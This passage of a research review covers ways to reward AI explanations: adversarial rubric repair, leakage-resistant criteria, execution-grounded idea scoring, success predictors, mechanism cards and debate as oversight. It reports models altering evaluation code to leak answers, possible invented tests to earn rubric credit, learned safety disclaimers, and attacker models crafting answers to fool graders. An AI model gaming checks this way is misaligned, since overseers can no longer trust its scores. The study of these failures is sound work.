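*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics for weaknesses before any model trained on them. In its method, RubricArmor, an AI model drafts a rubric and an attacker model writes a bad answer designed to get full marks. If the answer succeeds, a quality judge that has not seen the rubric decides whether the answer's fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia, and the revised rubric deducts marks for that error. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

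The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers.

One group of these sets, JudgeBench, pairs objectively right answers with wrong ones. Repair raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 62.1% to 73.6% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% when GLM-5.1 did. RubricArmor requires each criterion to state the facts needed to judge an answer, so its rubrics can reward true answers only where the models writing them state those facts correctly.

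Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 ordinary user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though often by a small margin, such as 72.05 to 71.62 on one general test. The gains remained after adjusting for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence that the models were not simply padding their answers. They did not measure reward hacking directly, because they did not track whether the training judge's scores diverged from a stricter judge's.

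Building each rubric takes many model calls, but this happens only once, before training. A mistake by the quality judge can end up in the rubric. For the slow reaction, an attack might reveal that the empty sentence "Other causes were considered and excluded" earns credit, and the repaired rubric might then require the explanation to name the test that excluded leaching. A model could still earn the credit by inventing a test. A quality judge that has only the rate curve could not confirm that "blocked sites" is the wrong answer.

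### Separating the question from the criteria

*PaperGym* is meant to avoid criteria that a model can satisfy by paraphrasing the question. Wang and colleagues had AI models divide 20,000 papers into research goal, background, method and experimental design. They wrote each question from the goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experiments. A model then proposed criteria from the question alone and from the question with the reference answer, and kept the ten it ranked most important.

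3.7% of the resulting criteria could be inferred from the question, compared with at least 11.9% in the earlier data sets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the criteria and measured how many could be inferred, so an independent check would be useful.

Training on PaperGym's data also produced better research plans, according to an AI judge. Comparing plans from three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the judge chose those from the version trained on PaperGym 58.1% of the time, the one trained on general science rubrics 28.2%, and the untrained model 13.7%. PaperGym's training questions were also more like the planning questions in the test, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing leakage.

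In the main experiments, ordinary rubric rewards alone raised average scores on five tests by 0.3 to 2.1 points, depending on the model's size. The gain was about 5 points when, before using these rewards, Wang and colleagues trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric.

Nobody carried out the plans. Wang and colleagues also left the papers' numerical results out of the reference answers, to discourage memorisation. That makes sense for plans, but a rubric for grading explanations of a slow reaction would have to include the result of the metal test.

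### Rewarding the result of an experiment

In the earlier study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, AI-generated ideas lost much of their appeal once researchers carried them out. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, therefore built a system that carries out ideas automatically. A language model turns each idea into code, a cluster of processors runs the code, and the system scores the idea by the measured performance.

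They chose two problems from AI research. One was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and the other was to improve another small model's mathematics within a fixed training time. They first tried a search, in which a leading AI model proposed a batch of ideas, received the results, and proposed variations and new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best human solutions took 2.1 minutes and scored 68.8%.

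Reinforcement learning was less successful. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose ideas, rewarding each idea by its measured performance and giving zero to any that failed to run. The average reward rose on both problems, but the best reward in each batch did not. On the training-speed problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end: swapping one standard component for another, and averaging saved copies of the model.

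The scoring rule helps explain this narrowing. On that problem the reward was 1 divided by the model's prediction error after 25 minutes of training. The original method earned about 0.307, and the best idea the searches found earned about 0.318. A failed run earned nothing, so an ambitious idea risked the whole reward for a possible gain of about 4%. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were also more likely to fail to run, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer answers and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear improvement.

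Models could also cheat when they were scored on a measured result. During development, they several times changed the code in ways that let the small model see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation code. Training also took a lot of computing power, since each step on this problem could use 1,024 processors at once. If every run had lasted the full 25 minutes, the 68 steps would have taken about 29,000 processor-hours.

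Even a genuine result shows only whether an idea works and leaves the explanation untested. One idea was to give the model being trained a "mathematical working memory", imitating how people keep facts in mind during a calculation. It reached 58.0% accuracy, ten percentage points above the original method. But the model that proposed it had already found a better training formula and was reusing it in later ideas, so the working memory may have contributed little. A reward based on accuracy would reinforce both the idea and its explanation, even if the explanation were false.

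### Learning from earlier experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang had suggested a cheaper approach, training a model on past experiments to predict results. Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *HARPA*. They had an automated research system attempt each of 1,222 proposals for computer experiments five times. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of two proposals would succeed. It was right on 81% of 186 new pairs, compared with 52% for the same model without this training.

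"Success" here meant that the system had carried out the experiment faithfully and without errors, so an experiment that refuted its hypothesis could count as a success. The predictor therefore saves money by predicting which proposals this particular system can handle, but it is little help in judging which hypotheses are true.

HARPA also writes proposals, using a description of what the research system can do. The research system successfully carried out 20 of 40 HARPA proposals, compared with 11 of 40 from an earlier proposal writer. That comparison does not test the predictor, because Vasu and colleagues did not use its scores to train the proposal writer. Training on those scores might favour easy experiments, as training did in Si and colleagues' study.

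A similar predictor for mechanism explanations would need a large record of explanations that later experiments supported or refuted. It would also inherit any bias in how scientists chose which explanations to test.

### Which mechanisms an experiment can settle in time

Si and colleagues' longest training run called for 68 batches of 128 ideas, or 8,704 experiments. A chemist doing one catalyst-cleaning test a day would need almost 24 years to do as many. Explanations need fewer experiments than ideas, because one set of tests on the reactor settles the cause of that slowdown for every explanation of it. A developer therefore needs only one investigation per question. Simulations such as those of Xie and colleagues can supply more questions cheaply, although a model that explains simulated reactions well may not do as well on real ones.

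This approach suits questions that a laboratory can answer in hours or days. It is too slow for a drug whose effect takes years to appear, and too expensive for a mechanism that only a large clinical trial or a new detector could test. Other mechanisms leave only indirect evidence, as when dissolved palladium settles back on its support before anyone tests the liquid. Nobody can rerun a past epidemic with cleaner water. For such questions, developers still have to reward someone's judgment of the evidence.

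### A card for the slow reaction

McCormick proposes giving reviewers a "mechanism card" with each mechanism explanation. The card would list the explanation's assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, the questions that can be answered from the evidence under those assumptions, and at least one result that would rule the explanation out. If several mechanisms survive, a "multiplicity statement" would list them and the conclusions that hold for all of them. McCormick would also require evaluating the explanation with tests for which the surviving mechanisms predict different results, much like Eulig's check under changed conditions.

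A short card for the claim that by-products blocked the catalyst's active sites might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption about the mechanism | One cause is responsible for most of the slowdown |
| Assumption about the measurements | Temperature and sampling stayed the same throughout the run |
| What the evidence shows | The rate fell, but the curve does not identify the cause |
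| Surviving alternatives | Loss of metal, shortage of reactant, or a combination of causes |
| Conclusion that holds for all of them | A new run with fresh catalyst and fresh reactant should start at the original rate |
| Tests that separate them | Add reactant, test the liquid for metal during the run, and clean the used catalyst |
| Result that would count against the claim | The rate stays low after a cleaning method known to remove these by-products |

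The last entry specifies the cleaning method because using the wrong one can give a misleading result. A chemist who had heated the chlorobenzene catalyst only in nitrogen might have wrongly ruled out blocked sites as the explanation.

McCormick accepts that scientists often have to act on partial evidence and asks only that they label it as partial. A card can also omit the true cause if nobody has thought of it. If a rubric gave credit for each entry, a model might learn to write plausible cards, just as Mahmoud and colleagues' model learned to add safety disclaimers.

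These standards are proposals. McCormick's pea-plant simulation shows the value of the right experiment, but it does not test whether people who read a card accept fewer false mechanisms. McCormick suggests scoring models on how many of the compatible answers they report, whether they separate the incompatible ones, how good their proposed tests are, and whether they give a single answer only when the evidence supports one. An experimenter could measure the card's effect by giving chemists the same false explanation with and without it.

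### Letting two models argue

Debate also shows reviewers the alternatives. Two speakers argue for different answers, and a judge chooses between them. An opponent has a reason to mention whatever the first speaker left out. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read arguments on both sides, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Early trials of debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers who had not seen the full passage were no more accurate with these arguments than without them, although extracts from the passage did improve their accuracy.

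Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues compared debates between two people with a "consultancy", in which one person argued alone for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges who could not read the passage the questions were about chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When more skilled humans replaced AI debaters, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, which suggests that greater skill at persuasion does the most harm when nobody argues back.

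Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate between AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. Some of that gain came from the debaters quoting a passage that the judges could not otherwise see. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

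The advantage seems to depend on the debaters knowing something the judge does not. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI models as judges. Debate helped when only the debaters could read the passage. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

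A debate between two models about the slow reaction, with only the rate curve as evidence, is closer to the second case. Neither model can cite a measurement that distinguishes blocked sites from leaching, so a judge who picks a winner may just be picking the more persuasive model. The debate could still help if it prompted the chemist to test the liquid. It would help less if both models were wrong and neither proposed a new experiment.
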